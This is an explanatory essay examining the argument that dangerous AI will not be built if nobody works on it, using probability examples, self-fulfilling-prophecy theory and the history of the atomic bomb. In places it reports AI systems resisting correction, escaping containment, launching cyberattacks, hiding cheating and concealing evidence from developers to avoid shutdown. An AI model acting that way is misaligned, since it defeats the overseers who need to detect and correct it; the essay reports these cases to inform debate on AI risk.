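# Self-defeating arguments against AI risk: "If nobody works on a dangerous AI, it will not be built"

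## What does the argument claim, and who has made it?

Some people respond to warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) by saying, "If nobody works on a dangerous AI, it will not be built." A dangerous AI here means a system that could cause a catastrophe if somebody built and ran it, either because people lost control of it or because people misused it. The reply starts from the fact that such a system, unlike an asteroid, has to be made by people. Some who give the reply conclude that there is nothing to worry about, some that the worriers should stop talking, and some that the worriers should stop working on AI. Each version may be self-defeating, meaning that accepting the argument would remove something its conclusion depends on.

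### What the warnings are about

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, sort fears about AI into two pathways, one of which is accident and misuse. AI could make biological and chemical weapons easier to design, putting them within reach of small groups that now lack the expertise. They cite 2022 research showing that a system for finding medicines could just as easily generate thousands of candidate chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known.

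Loss of control is the more prominent fear. The reasoning is that it is hard to specify exactly what an AI system should do, so its goals may differ from what its makers intended. Whatever those goals are, staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping the goals unchanged will usually help to achieve them, so a capable system has a reason to resist correction. If it can also improve its own design, it may become more capable than the people trying to correct it, and they may never regain control.

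In 2026 the people giving these warnings could also point to incidents. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, published that September, Bengio, a pioneer of the deep-learning methods behind current AI, described AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, warns that agents smarter than any living person may exist within a couple of years, with drives that no overseer shares, and that humanity may not survive the transition. Anthropic is a frontier developer, meaning a company or state project that trains AI systems at or near the most capable level of the time.

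Research at such companies includes capabilities research, which makes AI able to do more, and safety research, which aims to make it behave as intended. One project can be both. For example, teaching a chatbot to follow instructions makes it better behaved and a better product. The two can also compete. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's catalogue of objections to worrying about AI, records some developers' complaint that safety work is an overhead, and that groups which skip it will reach human-level AI faster and more cheaply. The distinction matters for the argument because "working on AI" covers both kinds of research, and a person who fears dangerous AI might do either.

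### A true sentence that settles little

The sentence "If nobody works on a dangerous AI, it will not be built" (the conditional, for short) is true, because building an AI system takes a great deal of labour as well as chips, electricity and data. "If nobody drives, nobody will die in a road accident" is true in the same way, but we can't infer from it how many people will drive tomorrow or whether their brakes work.

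A little probability shows how much the conditional leaves open. Let B stand for "somebody builds and runs a dangerous AI" and C for "a dangerous AI causes a catastrophe". Then

P(C) = P(B) × P(C given B) + P(not B) × P(C given not B).

The conditional sets only the last factor in the formula, which is zero because a system that nobody has built causes nothing. That leaves P(C) = P(B) × P(C given B), where P(C given B) is the conditional risk, the chance of catastrophe if the system exists. The conditional is equally true whether the overall chance of catastrophe is small or large. If the chance of building the system is 50% and the conditional risk is 10%, the overall chance is 5%. If both are 90%, it is 81%.

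Much of the misunderstanding in this debate comes from people discussing two different probabilities. Those who warn about AI often argue that a dangerous AI would be likely to cause harm if it were built. People who reply "Then don't build it" are talking about P(B), the probability that it is built, and they can accept everything the other side has claimed about the harm it would cause.

The phrase "nobody works on a dangerous AI" is also ambiguous. It can mean that nobody does any work that leads to such a system, or only that nobody sets out to make one. The conditional is certain only on the first, broader reading. On the second it can be false, since a team might produce a dangerous system while working on what it takes to be an ordinary product. Swoboda and colleagues also suggest that researchers working independently might each take a harmless step, and that the steps might add up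 to something dangerous when somebody combines them.

### "Nothing to worry about"

Written out with the premise it needs, the no-risk conclusion looks like this:

1. If nobody works on a dangerous AI, it will not be built.
2. Nobody will work on one, or those who do will recognise the danger and stop in time. (Usually unstated.)
3. Therefore there is nothing to worry about.

The argument depends entirely on line 2. The best-known statement close to this argument is by the psychologist Steven Pinker, in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 article adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. Pinker wrote that one can always imagine a "Doomsday Computer" that is malevolent, all-powerful, always on and tamperproof, and his answer to the threat was "Don't build one."

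Taken alone, that is the conditional turned into advice, but it comes late in a longer argument that gives reasons for line 2. Pinker wrote that he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to handle roughly any intellectual task. He explained their absence by saying that AGI would be commercially dubious and that the concept barely made sense. He saw intelligence as a collection of separate tools for separate problems, and the AI of the 2010s as a set of narrow programs that owed their success to faster chips and more data. He also thought that engineers develop AI like any other technology, in small steps, testing it before use and constantly adjusting it for safety. On his account, it would take a strange mixture of genius and stupidity to design an all-powerful machine and then give it control of the universe without testing it first.

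Pinker also made arguments that apply even if somebody does build AGI. He argued that intelligence is the ability to reach goals and does not bring with it a wish to dominate. In his view, humans have that wish because natural selection is competitive, and a designed system need not share it. He also argued that even a system that wanted power would need human cooperation to act in the physical world. So "Don't build one" is not his whole position, and he would presumably have called the danger remote even if somebody had been trying to build AGI. But his statement that nobody was trying described 2018, and Benton describes the frontier companies in 2026 as racing towards systems much smarter than any human.

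Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning and then chief AI scientist at Meta, came closer to the bare argument in 2023, in a Twitter exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of extinction through AI. LeCun said that nobody yet had a half-credible design for human-level AI, so debate about its safety was premature. The worst that could happen, he wrote, was that people would fail to make such systems safe "and we won't deploy them." Around the same time, he argued that AI systems would seek to dominate humans only if somebody designed them to, and that designers would obviously do the opposite. Yampolskiy quotes an earlier version of this argument, in which LeCun said engineers would have to be extremely talented to build such a system and extremely careless to leave out the safeguards.

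Pinker and LeCun place the stopping point differently. Pinker's people never start. LeCun's people may build and test a system, find that they cannot make it safe, and keep it off the market. That second picture is compatible with taking the danger seriously, since somebody has to do the tests and has to have the authority to stop. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, put the stopping point later still when he asked in 2016 whether people would not notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, mainly because of misuse.)

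Swoboda and colleagues call this argument "Checkpoints for Intervention" and cite Pinker's statement of it as perhaps the most succinct. In their reconstruction, a threatening superintelligence could arise only after humanity had passed several checkpoints, such as building it, giving up control over the resources it needs, and giving it access to weapons. The conclusion is that humans are able to prevent the catastrophe, because each checkpoint is an opportunity to intervene. Showing that there is no risk also requires showing that people will use this ability. For the checkpoint before building, Swoboda and colleagues name two assumptions under which they would: people can recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, and they will cooperate to keep anyone from doing so.

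Yampolskiy's catalogue lists a commercial variant without discussing it: large companies would never release a dangerous product, because it would hurt their reputation or profits. This version at least gives a motive for stopping. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a later and longer catalogue, replies to Pinker in a footnote that not building the doomsday machine is what the field of AI safety is trying to achieve, and that this calls for more caution and resources, not less.

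### "Stop talking about it"

The stop-warning conclusion needs a claim about cause and effect, and then a comparison:

1. If nobody works on a dangerous AI, it will not be built.
2. Talking about the danger, or studying it, leads people to work on such a system who would otherwise have left it alone. (Often unstated.)
3. The warnings do less to prevent a catastrophe than they do to bring it about. (Almost always unstated.)
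4. Therefore people should not discuss or study the danger.

Calls for silence about AI risk are easy to find, but they are rarely made on these grounds. The entry "Keep it Quiet" in Yampolskiy's catalogue is loosely related. It describes people who fear that public discussion of AI risk will lose the field funding, damage its reputation, bring on government regulation, and perhaps cause another "AI winter", a period in which money and interest dry up. Their reasoning is nearly the reverse of line 2. They object to warnings because they expect them to lead to less work on AI, whereas the stop-warning argument depends on warnings leading to more. The two are easy to confuse because the advice is the same.

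Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also report looser complaints that talk of superintelligence is fearmongering, will slow the adoption of useful products, or feeds a cycle of hype and disappointment. One writer they cite wants experts to play down AGI to calm the public. They also quote Pinker, who comes much closer to the argument itself when he writes that spreading fear about hypothetical disasters, "far from safeguarding the future of humanity, can endanger it". But Pinker was writing about catastrophic risks in general, and part of his concern was that constant talk of doom would make people lose faith in the future, which is a different harm from someone building a dangerous AI.

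A 2023 editorial in *Nature* clearly asserts line 2. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the editorial held that talk of an AI doomsday fuels a race among nations to develop the technology, which benefits the companies and weakens calls for regulation. The editors still wanted people to discuss AI's dangers, but they wanted the discussion to move to the harms that AI was already doing.

Alan Turing anticipated a related objection in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. He called it "Heads in the Sand": the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so let us hope and believe that they are impossible. Yampolskiy groups it with "Keep it Quiet" among the objections he attributes to bias, and in both cases people do turn away from an unwelcome prospect. But Turing's objector does not claim that attention causes the danger, and gives no reason for believing thinking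 machines are impossible except the wish that they were. Turing did not think the argument "sufficiently substantial to require refutation".

### "Then don't work on it"

The stay-away conclusion addresses the worried as workers, and it needs premises about what their absence would achieve:

1. If nobody works on a dangerous AI, it will not be built.
2. If the people who fear it stayed away, others would not simply do the work in their place. (Unstated.)
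3. Whatever the worried do to make AI safer counts for less than what they do to get it built. (Unstated.)
4. Therefore people who fear dangerous AI should not work on AI.

Line 2 is a claim about replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same work if a given person or company did not. Line 3 is far easier to believe of somebody who does capabilities research, such as training larger models, than of somebody who does safety research, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour.

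Sceptics sometimes make the argument by accusing people who worry about AI of inconsistency. Pinker called those who take the danger seriously "a bit" hypocritical, and mentioned that Elon Musk, who had described AI as more dangerous than nuclear weapons, ran a company that makes self-driving cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy report that other critics have made the same complaint about Musk. This is a loose version of the argument, because showing that people act against their beliefs does not show what would happen if they stopped.

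The recent statements come from people who share the fear. On 8 October 2026, Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He wrote that his own research had helped lead to the present danger. He also wrote that he had long played down colleagues' arguments that they were building something unsafe, believing what he needed to believe to continue work he loved, until ChatGPT made that impossible. The advice in the title is narrower than line 4. It applies to frontier companies, not to AI research as such, and the letter's subheading calls on their employees to join the fight for a safer future.

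Jacob Coxon went further a month earlier. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training a model and the most direct kind of capabilities research. In a resignation statement reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Coxon decided to leave the industry altogether. This was a personal decision, and the reasons in the statement are about how the companies behave, so it does not show that Coxon believed refusing to take part would stop dangerous AI from being built.

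Benton shared Coxon's fear and left Anthropic's safety team around the same time, but moved to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of the companies' systems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key staff still at Anthropic had publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Fear of dangerous AI is therefore not enough to lead someone from line 1 to line 4, and someone who has that fear and keeps the job may reject line 2 or line 3.

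## Does the argument defeat itself?

### From "nobody" to "we"

The claim "If nobody works on a dangerous AI, it will not be built" applies only when every person, company and state that could build the AI declines to work on it. In conversation, people tend to change "nobody works on it" to "we don't work on it" or "I don't work on it", and the resulting claims can be false even when the original is true. Suppose ten laboratories could build the system and nine decline. The tenth may still work on it, in which case we can't infer from the original claim whether the system will be built.

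The change is harder to notice with "we" than with "I", because "we" can refer to different groups within the same argument. When LeCun wrote that "we" would not deploy systems that people could not make safe, he could have meant Meta, AI researchers in general, or humanity. He was in a position to know something about Meta, but his claim is reassuring only if it is true of humanity. Pinker's "Don't build one" has the same problem, since the advice protects people only if everyone able to build such a machine follows it.

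Getting from "we" to "nobody" requires another premise, that if we hold back, everybody else will too. That is sometimes true, because if only one project in the world has the necessary chips and staff, nobody else can build the AI. But we can't tell from the conditional whether we are in that situation.

Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, grants that the objection would work in a perfectly coordinated world. People would not strictly need to know how to control an AI smarter than themselves, because they could "just" avoid every experiment with a non-trivial risk of producing an uncontrolled one. But he adds that humanity "is not a single mind but billions of them", divided among countries and companies with their own objectives.

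Suppose humanity did act as a single mind, so that whenever we chose not to work on a dangerous AI, nobody else worked on it either. People's belief in the no-risk conclusion would still undermine it.

### What happens when people believe it

People may refrain from building a dangerous AI because they think the danger is real. If somebody persuades them that there is nothing to worry about, they lose that reason to refrain.

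For example, suppose that building a certain system would bring a gain of 5, and that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 in the same units. The conditional risk, the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds the system, is 10%. Suppose also that everybody knows these figures and that whoever builds the system bears the whole loss (a developer who bore only part of it would have less reason to hold back). The expected loss is 10% of 100, or 10, which is more than the gain of 5, so nobody builds the system and the overall risk is zero.

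Now somebody points out, correctly, that the overall risk is zero, and people take this to mean that the system is harmless. They expect to gain 5 and lose nothing, so they build it. The conditional risk is still 10%, so the overall risk rises from zero to 10%. On average, the builders end up 5 worse off than if they had not built it.

| Conditional risk people believe in | Loss they expect | Do they build? | Actual overall risk |
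|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | 10 | No | 0% |
| 6% | 6 | No | 0% |
| 4% | 4 | Yes | 10% |
| 0% | 0 | Yes | 10% |

The table includes a row for 4% because people's estimate only has to fall below 5%, the point at which the expected loss equals the gain. They don't have to become convinced that the system is harmless.

The overall risk from a dangerous AI can be low even when the risk conditional on building it is high. If nobody has ever drowned in a reservoir because the whole town knows about its currents, the clean record does not show that swimming there is safe. The no-risk argument defeats itself because line 2, in the form "people will recognise the danger and stop", depends on people continuing to reject line 3, "there is nothing to worry about".

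An argument can defeat itself without being contradictory. In the example, "There will be no catastrophe" was true when somebody first thought it, and an observer who kept the thought private would have been right. The problem arises when the people whose caution made it true come to believe the caution was unnecessary.

The charge of self-defeat does not apply to someone who says "It is dangerous, so we will not build it", because that person still takes the 10% into account and refrains for that reason. "Nothing to worry about" can also be a harmless remark. An aeroplane passenger may have nothing to worry about because the crew works through its checklists, and the remark does harm only if the crew takes it as a reason to stop using them.

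The charge also doesn't apply to people who think that nobody will build the system for reasons other than fear. In 2018 Pinker thought that AGI would be commercially dubious. If the gain from building the system is zero, people won't build it even if they believe it is harmless, so reassuring them changes nothing. This defence holds only while the gain stays at zero. Pinker's other arguments, such as his argument that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, are about the conditional risk. If he is right and the true risk is 1%, the expected loss is 1 and building is a good bet. Anyone who can show that doesn't need the argument "If nobody works on it, it will not be built".

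The conclusion that people should stop warning about the danger has a related weakness. If people hold back because they have heard about the danger, those who never hear about it will not have that reason to hold back. In the example above, a newcomer would see the gain of 5 but not know about the 10%. Whether silence could still be the better policy is an empirical question about how people behave.

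### Predictions that change what they predict

Social scientists have studied this kind of feedback since at least the 1940s. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, gave it its best-known name and defined it as a false account of a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. His example is an invented bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but many depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. No bank can pay everyone at once, so this one fails. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, points out that later writers rediscovered or renamed the idea. The philosopher Karl Popper called it the "Oedipus effect", after the legendary king whose family fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it.

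Merton contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit is the same whatever astronomers predict. Whether people build a dangerous AI system depends on what they believe, as the bank's fate did, but how the system behaves once it is running is more like the comet's orbit. This is only a first approximation, because builders who have heard a warning may take more care, and developers train AI systems on text that includes the warnings. In the worked example, talk could move the overall risk between zero and 10% without changing the conditional risk.

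It is hard to show that a belief produced an outcome. Merton's main case was the exclusion of Black workers from American trade unions, which white unionists defended by saying that Black workers broke strikes. He argued that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, because it left Black workers unemployed, with few jobs open to them except those that strikers had left. His evidence was that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had begun to admit Black members. Anyone who claims that warnings create AI risk needs a similar comparison between what people build when they have heard the warnings and what they build when they have not.

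In a footnote, Merton also named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true. In the worked example, "There will be no catastrophe" is a suicidal prophecy if it persuades people to build the system. The warning "This system will cause a catastrophe" is also one if, as the speaker hopes, it persuades them not to build it.

A successful warning therefore leaves a misleading record. Merton observed that after a self-fulfilling prophecy, the prophet will cite events as proof that he was right from the beginning. When people heed a warning and nothing happens, a sceptic can cite events in the same way. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, did something similar in a 2017 column for *Scientific American*, citing the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions" as a reason for calm about AI.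 Many of those predictions were simply wrong, and Shermer's count is fair evidence against people who set dates for the end of the world. But nobody would be left to record a success, so the count could only be zero, and it combines groundless warnings with any that people acted on in time.

A published forecast can be right under certain conditions even if publishing it changes what happens, according to two papers from 1954. Herbert Simon, in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, considered opinion polls, which may lead some voters to join the side that is ahead and others to rally to the side that is behind. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered price forecasts. Farmers who read that a crop will sell at a high price may plant more of it and so bring the price down. In both cases, a forecaster who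 knows how people will react can look for a figure that allows for the reaction and so is correct after everyone has read it.

A forecast that comes true after people react to it is called a fixed point. Imagine a graph with the published forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, both from 0 to 100%. A line shows the result that follows each forecast, and a forecast comes true wherever this line meets the diagonal, because there the two are equal. The line starts on or above the diagonal, since no result can be below 0%, and ends on or below it, since no result can be above 100%. If the line has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, so a correct public forecast exists. The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone will find that forecast or that the outcome will be good.

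In the worked example the line does jump. Suppose that people go on treating the published overall risk as if it were the danger of the system itself. Any forecast below 5% leads them to build, and the result is 10%. Any forecast above 5% stops them, and the result is zero. None of these forecasts comes true. (At exactly 5% people are indifferent, and the forecast would be right only if they happened to build half the time.)

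The jump goes away if developers differ in how much they would gain from building. Suppose one developer has the chance to build, and its gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If the published risk is r%, the developer expects to lose r and builds if its gain is greater than r. The chance of that is (10 − r)/10. Multiplying by the true risk if the AI is built, 10%, gives an actual overall risk of (10 − r)%. The forecast is right when r = 10 − r, so r = 5. Publishing a forecast of zero would instead lead to a risk of 10%, and publishing 10% would lead to a risk of zero.

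So a correct public forecast exists, but it is above zero. Zero becomes correct again if the forecaster also publishes the conditional risk: "If anyone builds this, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, and for that reason we expect nobody to build it." A developer who believes the 10% expects to lose 10, and no gain in this example exceeds that, so nobody builds and the forecast of zero comes true. This forecast makes the same argument as "It is dangerous, so we will not build it," and it remains true after people have read and believed it.

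### "We will see the threat and stop"

LeCun's prediction that people will not deploy AI they can't make safe is best read as a claim that we will see the threat and stop, rather than that there is no threat. To stop in time, we need to test for the threat, which would be a waste of money if there were none, and decide in advance which results would be a reason to stop. So a person who holds LeCun's view has good reason to support much of what those who warn about AI are asking for.

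Read literally, LeCun's statement that non-deployment is the worst that can happen means that a dangerous system will never be deployed. Suppose a developer is testing a dangerous system. There is a 90% chance that the tests reveal the danger and, if they do, a 90% chance that the developer withholds the system. It is then withheld 81% of the time and released 19% of the time. With five such systems and independent outcomes, the chance that at least one is released is about 65%. These figures are invented, but the example shows that the disagreement is about how much warning people will get and how reliably they will act on it.

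Waiting until deployment to stop is also a problem, because people have to run a system to test it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy describe a catch-22 in which developers may have to build an artificial mind, switch it on and even release it to find out whether doing so was safe. Keeping a system off the market is a safeguard against misuse by customers, but that decision may come too late to prevent loss of control.

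The safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a good reason to expect a warning in a 2019 interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote. Shah argued that AI systems will probably fail in smaller ways before they fail in ways that cause extinction, and that people will learn from the smaller failures. Shah cited fairness as a precedent, because a great deal of research followed after somebody noticed that AI systems were treating people unfairly. Shah put the chance of things going well by default at about 90%.

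The incidents that Bengio described to the Security Council in 2026 fit the first half of this argument because they were serious but not catastrophic. The second half is less certain. Shah presumed that developers would learn from such failures and would not "just hack around it and fix it and redeploy it". Fixing a fault is quicker and cheaper than finding out what caused it, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which a company has done.

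People may also disagree about what they have seen. Swoboda and colleagues point out that advanced models have developed abilities their makers did not predict, and that tools for explaining a model's inner workings sometimes give plausible but misleading answers. They also observe that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, and LeCun assess the danger so differently that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Experts who disagree that much might not agree on whether a worrying test result shows a threat or an ordinary bug. A capable system might also conceal the evidence. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the journalist Kelsey Piper's point that a system able to predict that nervous developers would switch it off would try not to make them nervous.

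Swoboda and colleagues cite the response to a 2023 open letter as evidence that companies would not stop. The letter, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and no leading laboratory joined. Swoboda and colleagues argue that if companies would not pause while profits were still limited, we have little reason to expect restraint when the stakes are highest. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company could have declined because it thought the models of 2023 were safe, and still intend to stop if a test revealed something alarming, though that intention would be hard for outsiders to check.

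Timing makes the problem worse. Bengio notes that laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up, and that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive. Before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, including Bengio, expected its abilities to be decades away. A regulator that can halt a project has to exist before the alarming test result comes in, so people have to create it while the danger is still disputed. They are unlikely to do that if they think "we will stop in time" means there is nothing to worry about.

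A reply to Shermer makes the same point about safety research. In his *Scientific American* column, Shermer concluded that we have "plenty of time to build in fail-safe systems". Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, called a similar article of Shermer's "a jumble of misconstrued ideas". A critic quoted in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's survey objected to the structure of the argument. Shermer had offered the safety work already under way as a reason not to take the risk seriously, and the critic replied that such work happens because people do take the risk seriously. The argument has the same structure as the worked example, with fail-safe systems in place of the decision not to build. If the safety work makes people relax and they therefore stop doing it, they lose the protection that justified relaxing.

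The reply depends on a claim about motives, which has some support. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy mention that Musk followed his warnings about AI with a $10 million donation to keep it beneficial. But Shah disagreed with the critic about how much depends on worry. Shah said we would probably still be fine even if the field of AI safety vanished, as long as its existing work and conscientious AI researchers remained, because people would notice failures and correct them. Pinker made a related point, borrowing a remark from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" but just call it building bridges. On this view, safety is part of competent engineering, so engineers don't need to be frightened into working on it.

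The comparison with bridges helps the critic as much as it helps Pinker. Civil engineers don't need public warnings about collapse because they already believe that a badly designed bridge will fall, and they calculate its loads accordingly. Shah's point does limit the reply to Shermer, though, because developers will fix a fault that annoys customers whether or not they believe in catastrophe. Much safety work would therefore continue even if concern faded generally. Preparation for failures that nobody has seen yet is the work most likely to stop.

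## Has a warning ever helped to bring about the danger it described?

Most of the evidence on whether attention can create a danger comes from technologies other than AI. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an "attention hazard" as the extra risk that comes from the "mere drawing of attention" to a potent idea, even when the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from and has to work out which would succeed. Experts who keep discussing one kind of attack do part of that work for him, and they help him more if they identify their own weak points accurately. Bostrom distinguished this from an "idea hazard", where people learn something new to them, such as that splitting atoms could power a bomb.

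Concealing an idea can also draw attention to it, because an adversary who notices may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to suppress it.

Bostrom catalogued the ways information can do harm, but did not try to measure how often they occur. He wrote only that "one likes to believe" that studying a risk reduces it on balance. To learn more, we have to look at cases.

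### Szilard's attempt at silence

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about atomic bombs in 1933. He had realised that if a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could make an atom release two more, those two could do the same to other atoms, starting a chain reaction. Nobody yet knew of an element that would do this. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that British physicists received the idea coolly. They thought the chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the versions Szilard then had in mind.

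In January 1939 Szilard learned that physicists had split the uranium atom, a process called fission. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, he said about 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

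Whether a chain reaction was possible then depended on how many neutrons each fission released. Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the question, that he might later ask for secrecy. Joliot did not reply, and in March his team published the finding that fission does release neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and, after a long argument, agreed to hold their papers back. Szilard's friends then cabled Paris to propose that physicists send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, but that the journals not print them. Leading British physicists and a laboratory in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, though he doubted it would work.

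The French refused. They believed in open science, and they thought that a bomb was many years away and that nuclear power would come first. If they stayed silent and others did not, they would lose the credit and perhaps their funding. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Fermi had written to Joliot two days after Szilard without mentioning secrecy. An American press release had wrongly credited the Washington laboratory with the French discovery, so the secret seemed to be out already.

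In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. (The true figure is about 2.5.) According to Weart, this publication set off government-backed research in Britain and Germany and perhaps in the Soviet Union. But the French had published a measurement, not a warning, and the man giving the warnings had wanted it kept private.

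Silence worked better in 1940, when Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor. Columbia's George Pegram persuaded a furious Fermi not to publish the result. German scientists measured the same quantity incorrectly, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

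That silence depended on physicists warning one another. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a result that pointed towards plutonium, a material for bombs, because they had not seen its connection with fission and so did not know to withhold it. Gregory Breit, the physicist who then set up a voluntary system of censorship, had learned of the problem in long conversations with Szilard and his friend Eugene Wigner.

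### Fear of a German bomb

Szilard also took his warning to the American government. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of 1945, describes how he and Wigner consulted Albert Einstein, whose letter helped to persuade President Roosevelt to appoint a uranium committee in 1939. In April 1940 the committee heard that a large part of a Berlin research institute had turned to uranium. According to the report, members leaned towards pushing the work harder but made no definite recommendation. Einstein's letter, the most famous warning in the story, therefore had little effect at first.

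A British warning did more to bring about the danger it described. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum explaining that an atomic bomb would need far less uranium than people had supposed. They thought the weapon would kill so many civilians that it might be unsuitable for Britain to use. But they also wrote that Germany might be developing it, that no shelter would protect people on a large scale, and that the best reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar weapon". In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) uses the memorandum to ask why people build things that they believe could destroy civilisation.

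In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet bomb, explains that the memorandum led the British government to set up a committee of physicists. Churchill based his decision to build a bomb on their July 1941 report. In October, Roosevelt's science adviser briefed the president, who told him to explore the idea.

Germany essentially decided not to build an atomic bomb. When the armaments minister asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 how much money he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum. Holloway mentions an estimate that the whole German project employed about 1,000 people. Warnings about a German bomb were reasonable on the evidence available, and they did not make Germany more dangerous. But Germany never built a bomb, and the warnings helped to produce an American one.

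Fear of a German bomb started the Manhattan Project, but the work continued even after Germany surrendered. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined because of the German threat, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its own bomb project. Very few followed him. In a memoir published in 1985, Rotblat wrote that the most common reason colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity, while others hoped that the bomb would shorten the war with Japan. His account of their reasons is one man's recollection after forty years.

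Tallarita adds other motives, including national prestige and a sense that discovery is inevitable. James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, recalled realising in 1941 that some country was bound to build the bomb, because the ideas "could not be peculiar to us". He started taking sleeping pills, and two years later he was leading the British mission to the American project. The belief that a technology is inevitable can help to make it so if everyone who holds that belief starts building, and Tallarita expects a similar dynamic to produce superintelligent AI if it is feasible. But Chadwick had good reason for his belief. Holloway points out that physicists in several countries were following the same lines of research, and that four countries made decisions about a bomb during the war.

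### What the Soviet Union learned, and how

A 1940 *New York Times* article first alerted Soviet physicists to progress in nuclear research in the United States and Germany, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book. American officials later tried to limit such publicity. In 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had libraries report anybody who borrowed another 1940 article by the same journalist, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

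The young physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear physics had stopped appearing in American journals and correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Historians are cautious about the common claim that American secrecy gave Stalin the bomb. Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books in 1995, wrote that it is not clear whether the letter by itself would have made a difference. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that Stalin may never have seen it. Flerov had also been pressing for nuclear research before he wrote to Stalin. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, trace the Kremlin's interest to spies' reports on the British and American work.

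Even the spies had a limited effect at first. A copy of the British report reached Moscow in the autumn of 1941, but nobody acted on it. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, suspected a trick to make the Soviet Union waste its resources. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942. Two weeks after the Americans destroyed Hiroshima, he made it the country's highest priority, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people.

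Carnegie Quarterly reports that, by the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. It tested its first in August 1949, so the intelligence saved it two or three years. Holloway also thinks that Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans had told him. These estimates concern stolen secrets, which are far more useful to a builder than a warning, and they leave out the effect of Hiroshima, which showed that a bomb would work.

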